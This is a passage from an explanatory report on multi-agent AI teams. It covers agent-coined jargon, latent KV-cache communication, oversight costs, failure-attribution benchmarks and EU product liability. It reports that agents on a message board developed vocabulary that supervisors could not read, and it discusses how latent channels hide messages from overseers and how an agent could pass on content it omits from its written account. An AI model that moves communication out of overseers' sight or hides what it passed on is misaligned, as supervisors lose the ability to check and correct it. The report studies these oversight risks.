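The investigation took a lot of work because there were many agents, they ran for a long time, and each one's actions depended on messages from others. Specialization explains little of this difficulty, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model.

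### Words that outsiders misread

Wijk and colleagues found messages on the board hard to understand without a lot of context. They thought a recurring word was the name of a phase in a large project until their third visit, when they learned it was part of an agent's name. The agents also gave ordinary words special meanings. An agent was "poisoned" if it had already seen the answer to its task in a way it thought would disqualify it, and the scorer was "causal" if it checked how an agent had got the answer.

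Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. The investigators suggest that the agents shared a lot of context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The board also limited message length, which encouraged abbreviations. So a group can be hard for outsiders to follow even if its members do not specialize.

Specialization can make the problem worse, for reasons that Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, set out in a model of human organizations. Two people who work together agree on a code, which sorts all the problems they might meet into groups and gives each group a word. They can learn only a limited number of words. Someone who hears word k still has to work out which of the nₖ problems in that group has come up, at a cost d(nₖ) that rises with nₖ. If the word comes up with frequency pₖ, the average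 cost is

D = Σₖ pₖ · d(nₖ)

The best code keeps D as low as possible by using precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

Suppose the billing company has a tax team and a data team. Both meet the same four kinds of problem: rounding, currencies, dates and missing records. Rounding makes up 70% of the tax team's problems, and missing records make up 70% of the data team's. For each team, the other three kinds make up 10% each. If each team can learn only two words, the tax team does best with one word for rounding and another for everything else. An agent on that team has to check one kind of problem when it hears the first word and three when it hears the second, for an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 kinds.

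| Language used for a team's problems | Kinds of problem to check, on average |
|---|---|
| The team's own code | 1.6 |
| A common code for both teams | 2.0 |
| The other team's code | 2.8 |
| A code the listener does not know | 4.0 |

A shared code increases the amount of checking by 25%, because it can't have a precise word for each team's most common problem and still cover the other problems. With separate codes, each team works faster, but a supervisor who has learned neither code has to check everything.

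Crémer and colleagues find that a common code is more worthwhile when teams gain a lot from working together, imprecise messages do little harm, or the teams meet similar problems. If their problems differ too much for a common code, a manager who knows both teams' codes can translate. In the model, teams never do best with partly overlapping dialects. The researchers consider this result too strong for real organizations, but think it reflects a disadvantage of having to learn many sets of words.

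Misunderstanding a familiar word can be more dangerous than not knowing an unfamiliar one. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues recount that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" but Army pilots did not. The two services also used the same abbreviation for different areas, one inside northern Iraq and the other outside it, and nobody had a reason to ask what either term meant.

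An organization can help specialized groups understand one another by developing a common vocabulary. The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, did this in 2002 and 2003 for groups of scientists and engineers that could not understand one another's language. It based the vocabulary on statistical process control. Coordination improved and took less of managers' time.

In Crémer and colleagues' model, teams use different codes because people can learn only so many words. AI agents can probably handle far more, so they might have less need for separate codes and could all use one very large and precise language. This would remove the misunderstandings between teams, but people still might not be able to learn the language.

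The model also assumes that an organization chooses the best code for its own work. On the message board, the agents developed the vocabulary themselves, and nobody considered whether a supervisor would understand it. A company could require its agents to use words that people already know, and accept some loss of speed. It could also use an AI translator, but then it would have to trust the translation, as Wijk and colleagues had to trust their analysts.

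### Messages without words

Agents can also communicate without language. Inside a language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, distinguishes several kinds of these numbers. An *embedding* is the list that enters the model's first layer, and a *hidden state* is the list that one layer passes to the next. The *KV cache* stores numbers that the model calculates for every token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. It works as the model's memory of what it has read and written.

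Ordinarily, an agent turns its hidden states into text one token at a time, and the recipient turns the text back into numbers. In *latent communication*, the agent sends the numbers directly. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 can convey at most about 17 bits of information. A hidden state of 1,024 numbers, as in one very small model, takes up more than 16,000 bits if each number is stored in 16 bits. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but the difference helps explain why researchers consider text a bottleneck.

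*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent writes text. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each of the first three feeds its latest hidden state back in as its next input, usually for a few dozen steps. It then passes its whole KV cache to the next agent, which continues as if it had processed everything in the cache itself.

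The researchers compared LatentMAS with agents that exchanged text, using small open models on nine tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming. LatentMAS was about four times as fast and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens. They report that accuracy improved by an average of 2.8% when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% when three experts reported to a summarizer. Their detailed results for the Qwen models show smaller differences, averaging about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, so speed is a better reason to use the method than accuracy.

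*Cache-to-Cache*, a method from Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), works between different models. A small neural network converts the sender's cache into a form the recipient can use and adds it to the recipient's own cache. On four tests, this was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than text and 2.5 times as fast on average. For one pair of models, an exchange took less than half a second with Cache-to-Cache and about 1.6 seconds with text, most of which the sender spent writing 80 tokens.

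A supervisor of the LatentMAS team could read the instructions to each agent and the solver's final answer, but nothing in between. If the refiner made a mistake, no message would contain it. The supervisor could save the caches, but they are large tables of numbers that a person can't read as text.

It is unclear whether the agents are even telling one another anything. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the recipient the wrong cache. In one experiment, which used a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, the sender saw a list of four invented names, each paired with an invented word. The recipient saw only one of the words and had to choose which of the four names it belonged to, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

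| Cache the recipient received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The right one | 100% |
| One made from a list that could not answer the question | 23–25% |
| One made for a different question | 11–12% |
| All zeros | About 2% |

When the recipient was given the cache for a different question, it did worse than guessing because it usually used the wrong information, and about 64% of its answers matched the list in that cache. So a cache can transmit facts perfectly, but it can also mislead the recipient.

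On ordinary tests, where the recipient could solve the problem by itself, which question the cache came from hardly mattered. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, but using a cache from a different question reduced it by only 0.4 points. Because the recipient benefited from a normal cache whatever it was about, Cheng and colleagues warn that better scores do not prove that agents have shared their thoughts.

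They also tested the published version of Cache-to-Cache and could not detect it transmitting the sender's facts. Fu and colleagues' own experiment supports this finding. They compared Cache-to-Cache with giving the recipient more training. About three quarters of the improvement remained when the sender was a copy of the recipient and so had no new information to send.

Swapping caches can show a supervisor that a channel can transmit facts, but not what the agents used it for. Zou and colleagues tried to recover the content with a "debug mode", in which each agent produces both hidden reasoning and a written answer from the same information. Only the hidden reasoning goes to the next agent. The researchers checked 100 school mathematics problems by hand. The written text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the agents' final answer was right, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 where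 the final answer was wrong.

This could help developers find mistakes, but the text is what the agent writes when asked to do the same work in words, not a translation of the cache. Matching results don't show that the two contain the same information, since both versions can succeed because a problem is easy, or fail for different reasons because it is hard. An agent that passed on something it was not supposed to might also leave it out of the text. Writing the text uses up much of the time that latent communication saves, though a company could do it for only a sample of jobs.

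Latent communication is still mostly a research method. OpenAI's subagents, the agents on Anthropic's forums and the agents on the message board all communicated in text. Fu and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion weights and leave complex agent work for future research. Companies that use a model over the internet usually receive only its text, so they could not build such a system without the provider's help. Fu and colleagues also suggest that sending caches could protect privacy because it exposes less text, but exposing less text also makes oversight harder.

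These methods currently work best for agents that are not specialized in their weights. LatentMAS needs no extra training, but it requires models with the same internal structure. Cache-to-Cache can connect different models, but someone has to train a converter for each pair. If each direction needs its own converter, twenty different models would need 380, while twenty copies of one model would need none. The fastest and least readable communication may therefore make generalists more attractive than specialists.

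### Adding oversight to the model

Becker and Murphy's coordination cost leaves out any oversight that a team's builder does not pay for. The following numbers illustrate how much this omission could matter, but they are not an estimate.

Take the earlier example in which the returns to narrowness, θ, are 0.5. Each agent in a team of n produces 10 · n^0.5 and spends 0.1n on coordinating with the others. Now suppose that overseeing each agent costs another 0.9n. The builder who ignores oversight faces a cost of 0.1n and chooses 2,500 agents, as before. Counting oversight raises the cost to 1.0n, and the best choice becomes

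n = (0.5 × 10 / 1.0)² = 25

| | 25 agents | 2,500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tasks each agent does | 4% | 0.04% |
| Output per agent | 50 | 500 |
| Coordination cost per agent | 2.5 | 250 |
| Oversight cost per agent | 22.5 | 2,250 |
| Net output, ignoring oversight | 47.5 | 250 |
| Net output, counting oversight | 25 | −2,000 |

To the builder, the large team looks more than five times as good as the small one, but it costs far more than it produces once someone pays for oversight. The builder could also keep the large team and skip most of the oversight, leaving customers or the public to bear the risk.

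Better tools for reading agents' communication would make larger teams worthwhile. If they reduced the oversight cost from 0.9n to 0.2n, the best team would have 278 agents. Supervisors would then spend less on each message but have many more agents to follow.

The example assumes that an agent takes more effort to oversee as its team grows. If overseeing each agent reduced net output by 22.5 whatever the size of the team, the best size would still be 2,500, with a net output of 227.5 per agent. The effort per agent could plausibly stay fixed if a supervisor can check each agent's work against that agent's own requirements. It is more likely to rise if, as on the message board, understanding one agent means finding out what it read from many others. A company could learn which applies to its own agents by measuring how long its supervisors take to explain decisions made by teams of different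 sizes.

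## Finding who is responsible when many agents contributed

A supervisor who can read every message may still not know which agent caused a failure. In the message board incident, investigators could trace nearly every message they sampled to its author, but a message's author may not be the agent that caused the failure.

"Responsible" can also mean different things. Suppose the billing company's new software charges customers the wrong sales tax. Causal attribution means finding the agent whose action at a particular step caused the error. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which usually depends on what someone knew and could have done. An engineer who skipped a test to save time might deserve some blame. Legal liability is about who has to pay, which may be a company even if nobody there acted badly.

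### Why teams hide individual contributions

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, illustrates the problem with two workers who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. The total weight they load shows how productive the pair is, but not how much each worker contributed. Alchian and Demsetz called measuring each worker's contribution *metering*. When metering is difficult, each worker can slack off and let the other bear part of the loss. Their remedy is for one person to specialize in monitoring the team and keep whatever remains after paying the others, which gives that person a reason to monitor well.

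In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed why a team cannot solve the problem just by sharing its output. Suppose each of two workers can add $100 to the output, but would want at least $60 for the effort. Both efforts are worthwhile, but if the workers split the output equally, each gains only $50 from their own effort, so neither makes it.

No other way of splitting the output gives both workers full incentives. Let sᵢ(x) be what worker i receives when the output is x. To have full incentives, every worker must receive the whole of any extra dollar:

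sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every i

But if the team shares out exactly what it produces, the payments from an extra dollar must add up to one dollar:

Σᵢ sᵢ′(x) = 1

With two or more workers, the two equations cannot both hold. Holmström's solution requires an outsider who can keep the output when the team falls short. Suppose the outsider pays each of two workers $100 if the output reaches $200 and nothing otherwise. A worker who expects the other to make the effort now gains $40 by making it too, and nobody has to find out who shirked. The scheme can still fail, because a worker who expects the other to shirk has no reason to try.

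An AI agent that doesn't mind effort has no reason to shirk, so Holmström's argument does not apply to it directly. A joint result still does not show what each agent contributed. Developers already face this problem in training, because giving every agent the same reward when the team succeeds also rewards agents that did nothing useful.

The companies that supply the agents do have private interests, so the argument can apply to them.

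Measuring what each member of a team contributed is in one respect easier with AI agents than with people. The agents leave transcripts, and a developer can often rerun a job with one step changed, whereas a crew loading trucks can't repeat a day with only one worker's effort changed.

### One failure, three answers

*Failure attribution* means identifying which agent, at which step, caused a collective's failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it by imagining a correction. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For each step i of a failed run, let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected that step and the agents had carried on from there. The decisive error is at step

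i* = min{ i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

The responsible agent is whichever agent took the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

Suppose a writing agent puts the wrong tax rate into the billing software. Two testers then check the code in turn, and both miss the error. Correcting any one of these three mistakes would have prevented the failure. Under Liao and colleagues' definition, the writing agent is responsible because it acted first.

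*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead traces responsibility to the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. The team can still recover as long as an agent whose job is to catch the error has yet to act. Under this rule, the second tester is responsible because it missed the last chance to catch the error.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides responsibility among the agents. It starts from an imaginary run in which all three agents do their jobs correctly, then puts their actual mistakes back one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. In each order, the agent whose mistake turns success into failure gets the responsibility. Here the run fails only when all three mistakes are present, so that agent is always the last one. Each agent comes last in two of the six orders and therefore gets a third of the responsibility.

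*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains why testing one step at a time would be misleading here. Correcting any one of the three mistakes makes the run succeed, so each agent looks fully responsible and the shares add up to 300%. The paper's method runs a step again, and the new attempt may also be wrong, whereas the calculation above replaces each mistake with perfect work.

This changes the shares. Suppose the writer makes this error in 20% of attempts, and each tester overlooks it half the time. Fresh attempts by all three would still fail 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the Shapley values divide the remaining 95 percentage points among the three agents.

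| Rule | Writer | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest error | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Missed recovery | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Shapley value, compared with perfect work | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Shapley value, compared with typical work | 47% | 24% | 24% |

The writer now has the largest share of the blame because its mistake was the most unusual. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that used Shapley values to distribute blame in formal models. Calculating these values exactly soon becomes impractical as teams grow. Twenty agents have more than a million possible subsets, and each subset may need several runs, so *Causal Agent Replay* estimates the values from a sample of orderings.

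The company can't work out what to repair from any of these rules. Halving the writer's error rate would cut the failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, and halving the rate at which either tester misses the error would do the same. The company should make whichever improvement is cheapest, regardless of who was responsible for this failure.

Some failures have no decisive error under Liao and colleagues' definition. If the software has both a wrong tax rate and missing customer data, correcting only one leaves it broken. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their cases, three agents had to find the missing character in a short program. One agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, the coordinator passed them on unchecked, and another agent made up a solution based on them. Their method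 attributed the failure to the made-up solution, because correcting either of the earlier steps would have helped but not fully solved the problem.

Other errors are visible only in several agents' records together. The tax agent and the invoice agent that rounded differently, for example, each followed a reasonable rule, and changing either rule would have removed the conflict. The earliest-error rule would select whichever agent acted first, which seems arbitrary. To find such errors, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, first ask a model whether the whole record contains a certain type of error, then which agent or agents caused it. According to a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, most attribution methods still assume a single cause with a single effect.

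### How often models find the right agent and step

Reading long records takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. The first widely used benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 are short runs by teams of agents that software assembled, and 58 are mostly longer runs by a team that people designed. The simplest method is to give a language model the whole record and ask what went wrong. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, this method identified the right agent in 60% of the short runs and 48% of the longer ones, but the right step in only 16% and 5%.

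Newer methods do better. Liao and colleagues' method maps which steps used information from which others, and traces the failure back through them. It then asks a model, for each of up to four candidate steps, whether correcting it would have prevented the failure. The method found the right step in 50% of the short runs and 33% of the longer ones, compared with 19% and 4% for choosing at random.

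Chen and colleagues later collected 220 failures in TraceElephant, which also records what each agent could see. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,140 failures from much longer runs. The table gives the highest accuracy reported in these papers.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average number of steps | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, software-designed teams | 126 | 9 | 69% | 53% |
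| Who&When, human-designed team | 58 | 52 | 74% | 33% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 20–29 model calls in two of its three systems | 67% | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | 51% | 24% |

The 53% comes from Wang and colleagues' method, which, unlike Liao and colleagues', has access to the correct answer to the task the agents failed. The rows are also hard to compare because the benchmarks define responsibility differently. In the case of the writer and the two testers, the responsible agent would be the writer in LongRCA Bench and the second tester in TraceElephant.

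Finding the right agent is much easier than finding the right step, but a method can get some of the agents right without understanding the run. In LongRCA Bench, the best method names the right agent 51% of the time, while always naming the role most often responsible in each of the five sources would be right 40% of the time.

Experts also disagree about which agent and step caused a failure. When two people labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same role 66% of the time and the same step only 40% of the time. In more than a third of the pairs, the chosen steps were over 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) found that experts differed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another considers either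 order acceptable.

According to In and colleagues, models did badly on earlier benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks accept only one answer. This explains part of the low step accuracy but probably not all of it, since the best method on LongRCA Bench agreed with the final label much less often than two people agreed with each other. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the choice of models. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues' results for the full benchmark come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

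High scores can also be misleading. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark, contains 12,326 failures that its builders made by inserting an error into a successful run. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only errors that turned the success into a failure, so they know where each failure began. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that inserted errors can be recognized by their wording. For two of the systems in the benchmark, a simple program found 95% to 100% of the errors by judging each step by itself, without comparing it with what other agents had said. On one of these systems, general language models found only 56% to 59%.

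Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels for that system scored almost 100%. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the faulty step, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The models had learned to rely on the recorded reasoning ending at the error.

Xu and Gao found a similar problem in another benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural failures. Their simple program and GPT-4.1 both identified the right step 50% of the time. But on natural failures alone, the program was right 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 55%. A company that chose a tool by its overall score could get one that diagnoses real failures poorly.

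### Longer records, larger teams and missing inputs

Methods for finding the responsible step tend to be less accurate on longer records. Wang and colleagues' method found the right step in 45% of the short Who&When runs and 21% of the longer ones, averaged over six models. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods, which found it in 30% to 36% of Who&When runs but only 3% to 13% of the longer LongRCA runs. They point out that the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and teams, so length may not be the whole explanation.

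How much happens after an error may matter more than the total length of the run. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, models identified the step with the error 8% of the time when it was in the first third of the run and 52% of the time when it was in the last third. A poor plan can take a long time to cause visible trouble. But accuracy hardly varied with position in the other two systems, so the effect depends on how the team of agents works.

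There is very little evidence on how the number of agents affects the difficulty of finding who is responsible. *POIROT* (2026) used 121 of the short Who&When runs, of which 23 involved two agents, 89 involved three and 9 involved four. Results from such small teams are weak evidence about twenty specialists, let alone 1,200 agents. None of these benchmarks compares specialists with generalists doing the same work.

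Chen and colleagues' results suggest that failures are easier to attribute to some specialists than to others. In one system, models identified the responsible agent in 53% of failures caused by data-processing agents and 22% of those caused by web-search agents. Chen and colleagues think this is because a program that fails to read a file leaves a clear trace, while a search result can be ambiguous.

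How accurately a method can find the responsible agent also depends heavily on what the records contain. Most benchmarks show only what the agents wrote. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the descriptions of how the team was set up, one method's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% for identifying the responsible step. Without the inputs, nobody can tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. A company can save these inputs if it uses its own agents, but it may never see them if it buys specialized agents from several suppliers.

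### The problem of many hands

Suppose a company sells a gas boiler controller built from three agents, each from a different supplier. One reports the weather forecast, another plans the heating, and the third checks that the plan is safe. One winter night, the forecasting agent reports a temperature of 20. It means 20 degrees Fahrenheit, or about −7 Celsius, but the planning agent assumes Celsius and turns off the heating. The safety agent makes the same assumption and approves the plan. The pipes in a customer's house freeze and burst, causing €60,000 of damage.

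Each agent may have passed all its own tests. The forecasting agent's engineers may not have known that anyone would use it with agents that expect Celsius, and the safety agent's engineers may have expected someone else to check the units. The manager who approved the controller may have seen only three good test reports.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought individuals remain responsible for what they helped to cause, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He did not think the answer was to blame only the person at the top, or to blame the organization and excuse everyone in it.

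Ignorance is a much more common excuse when people and agents have narrow jobs. It is not always a valid excuse, because people can be at fault for failing to find out. The manager could have asked whether anyone had tested the three agents together. If the company counts as a group agent in List's sense, it might also deserve blame, but that would not excuse the manager.

### What EU law requires

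The owner of the flooded house does not have to settle these questions to get compensation. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products.

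The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. A component can be software too, or a digital service that the product needs in order to work. The Directive's introduction gives the example of traffic data for a navigation system, and a weather forecast for a heating controller is much the same. (Free and open-source software that people develop outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product is still liable for the product.)

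A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account the effects that other connected products could foreseeably have on it. If a controller turns off the heating in a hard frost, the owner can therefore argue that the controller is defective, without showing which of its agents failed.

Suppliers are also liable if a defect in their component made the whole product defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are liable *jointly and severally*, which means the owner can demand the full €60,000 from any of them. The companies then divide the cost among themselves under national law.

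A supplier can escape liability if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. If the controller company never told its suppliers which unit to use, all three might have this defence, leaving the company with the entire cost. If it had specified Celsius, the forecasting supplier would have a much weaker defence.

The owner normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive makes this easier in several ways:

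- If the owner presents a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the owner may only need to show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

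Companies can try to rebut all of these presumptions. The owner's biggest difficulty may be that a company can disclose only the evidence it has. If the controller company saved the three agents' outputs but not their inputs, it may have no evidence of which unit each agent expected.

The EU's AI Act could help with this, though it does not give the owner a separate right to compensation. It imposes duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and *deployers*, who use them in their work. The duties are heaviest for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These can include a system that serves as a safety component of a gas appliance, if the appliance needs an outside safety assessment.

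A high-risk system must automatically record events while it runs, and providers and deployers must keep the records under their control for at least six months. The provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information, technical access and other help they will give. Makers of general-purpose AI models must give documentation to companies that build on those models. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells one under its own name, can become subject to the provider's duties.

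If the boiler controller is high-risk, its maker would need records of its operation and an agreement with each supplier. If the maker broke one of these rules, that could help the owner establish a defect, provided the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage. But the Act does not clearly require one continuous record connecting every agent's inputs to every other agent's outputs. These duties do not yet apply to safety components of products like boilers. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028.

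The Product Liability Directive covers death and injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the billing company's customers could not use it to recover sales tax that the company's agents overcharged. Businesses cannot claim under it either. Customers could still demand their money back under their contracts, but a claim against a supplier they have no contract with would depend on national law and might require proof that the supplier was at fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

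### Liability without a culprit

If the company that sells or deploys a team of agents always has to pay for harm the team causes, victims do not need to find out which agent was at fault. The company chose the agents, decided how they would work together and profits from the result. It can also test the whole team, which no supplier can do alone. Having to pay gives the company the same reason to watch the team that Alchian and Demsetz's monitor has.

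There is a strong argument for compensating victims without first finding the faulty agent. Doing so makes a lack of transparency inside the team of agents the company's problem rather than the victim's. It could also discourage the company from building a team it cannot understand, because it would have to pay for failures it could neither predict nor explain.

The suppliers' incentives are harder to get right. If the controller company pays everything, the forecasting supplier has little reason to improve, apart from the risk of losing a customer. If the four companies always split the cost equally, Holmström's problem returns, with companies instead of workers. Each company would pay only €15,000 of the flood's €60,000 cost, so a supplier would save money by skipping a €20,000 precaution that was certain to prevent the flood.

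The law could divide the cost according to fault, so that a supplier that skipped a worthwhile precaution pays more. But this again requires finding out which agent failed and why. Alternatively, the contracts could make every supplier pay a large penalty whenever the controller fails, as Holmström's outsider does. Small suppliers may be unable to afford such penalties, and careful ones may refuse the risk. The Directive allows a manufacturer to give up its right to recover money from a small software supplier, to help such companies survive.

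Paying the owner also does not prevent another flood. The controller company still has to discover that the agents assumed different temperature units. If it replaces the safety agent with another that assumes Celsius, the system can flood again.

Holding the company in charge liable also requires that such a company exist. For the boiler controller, it is the manufacturer that combined the three agents. But if a homeowner's own assistant hires a forecasting agent and a planning agent on an open marketplace for a single night, a court might have trouble deciding whether anyone combined them into a product. The homeowner might then have to sue one agent's supplier and show that the agent was defective, using records that three companies hold.
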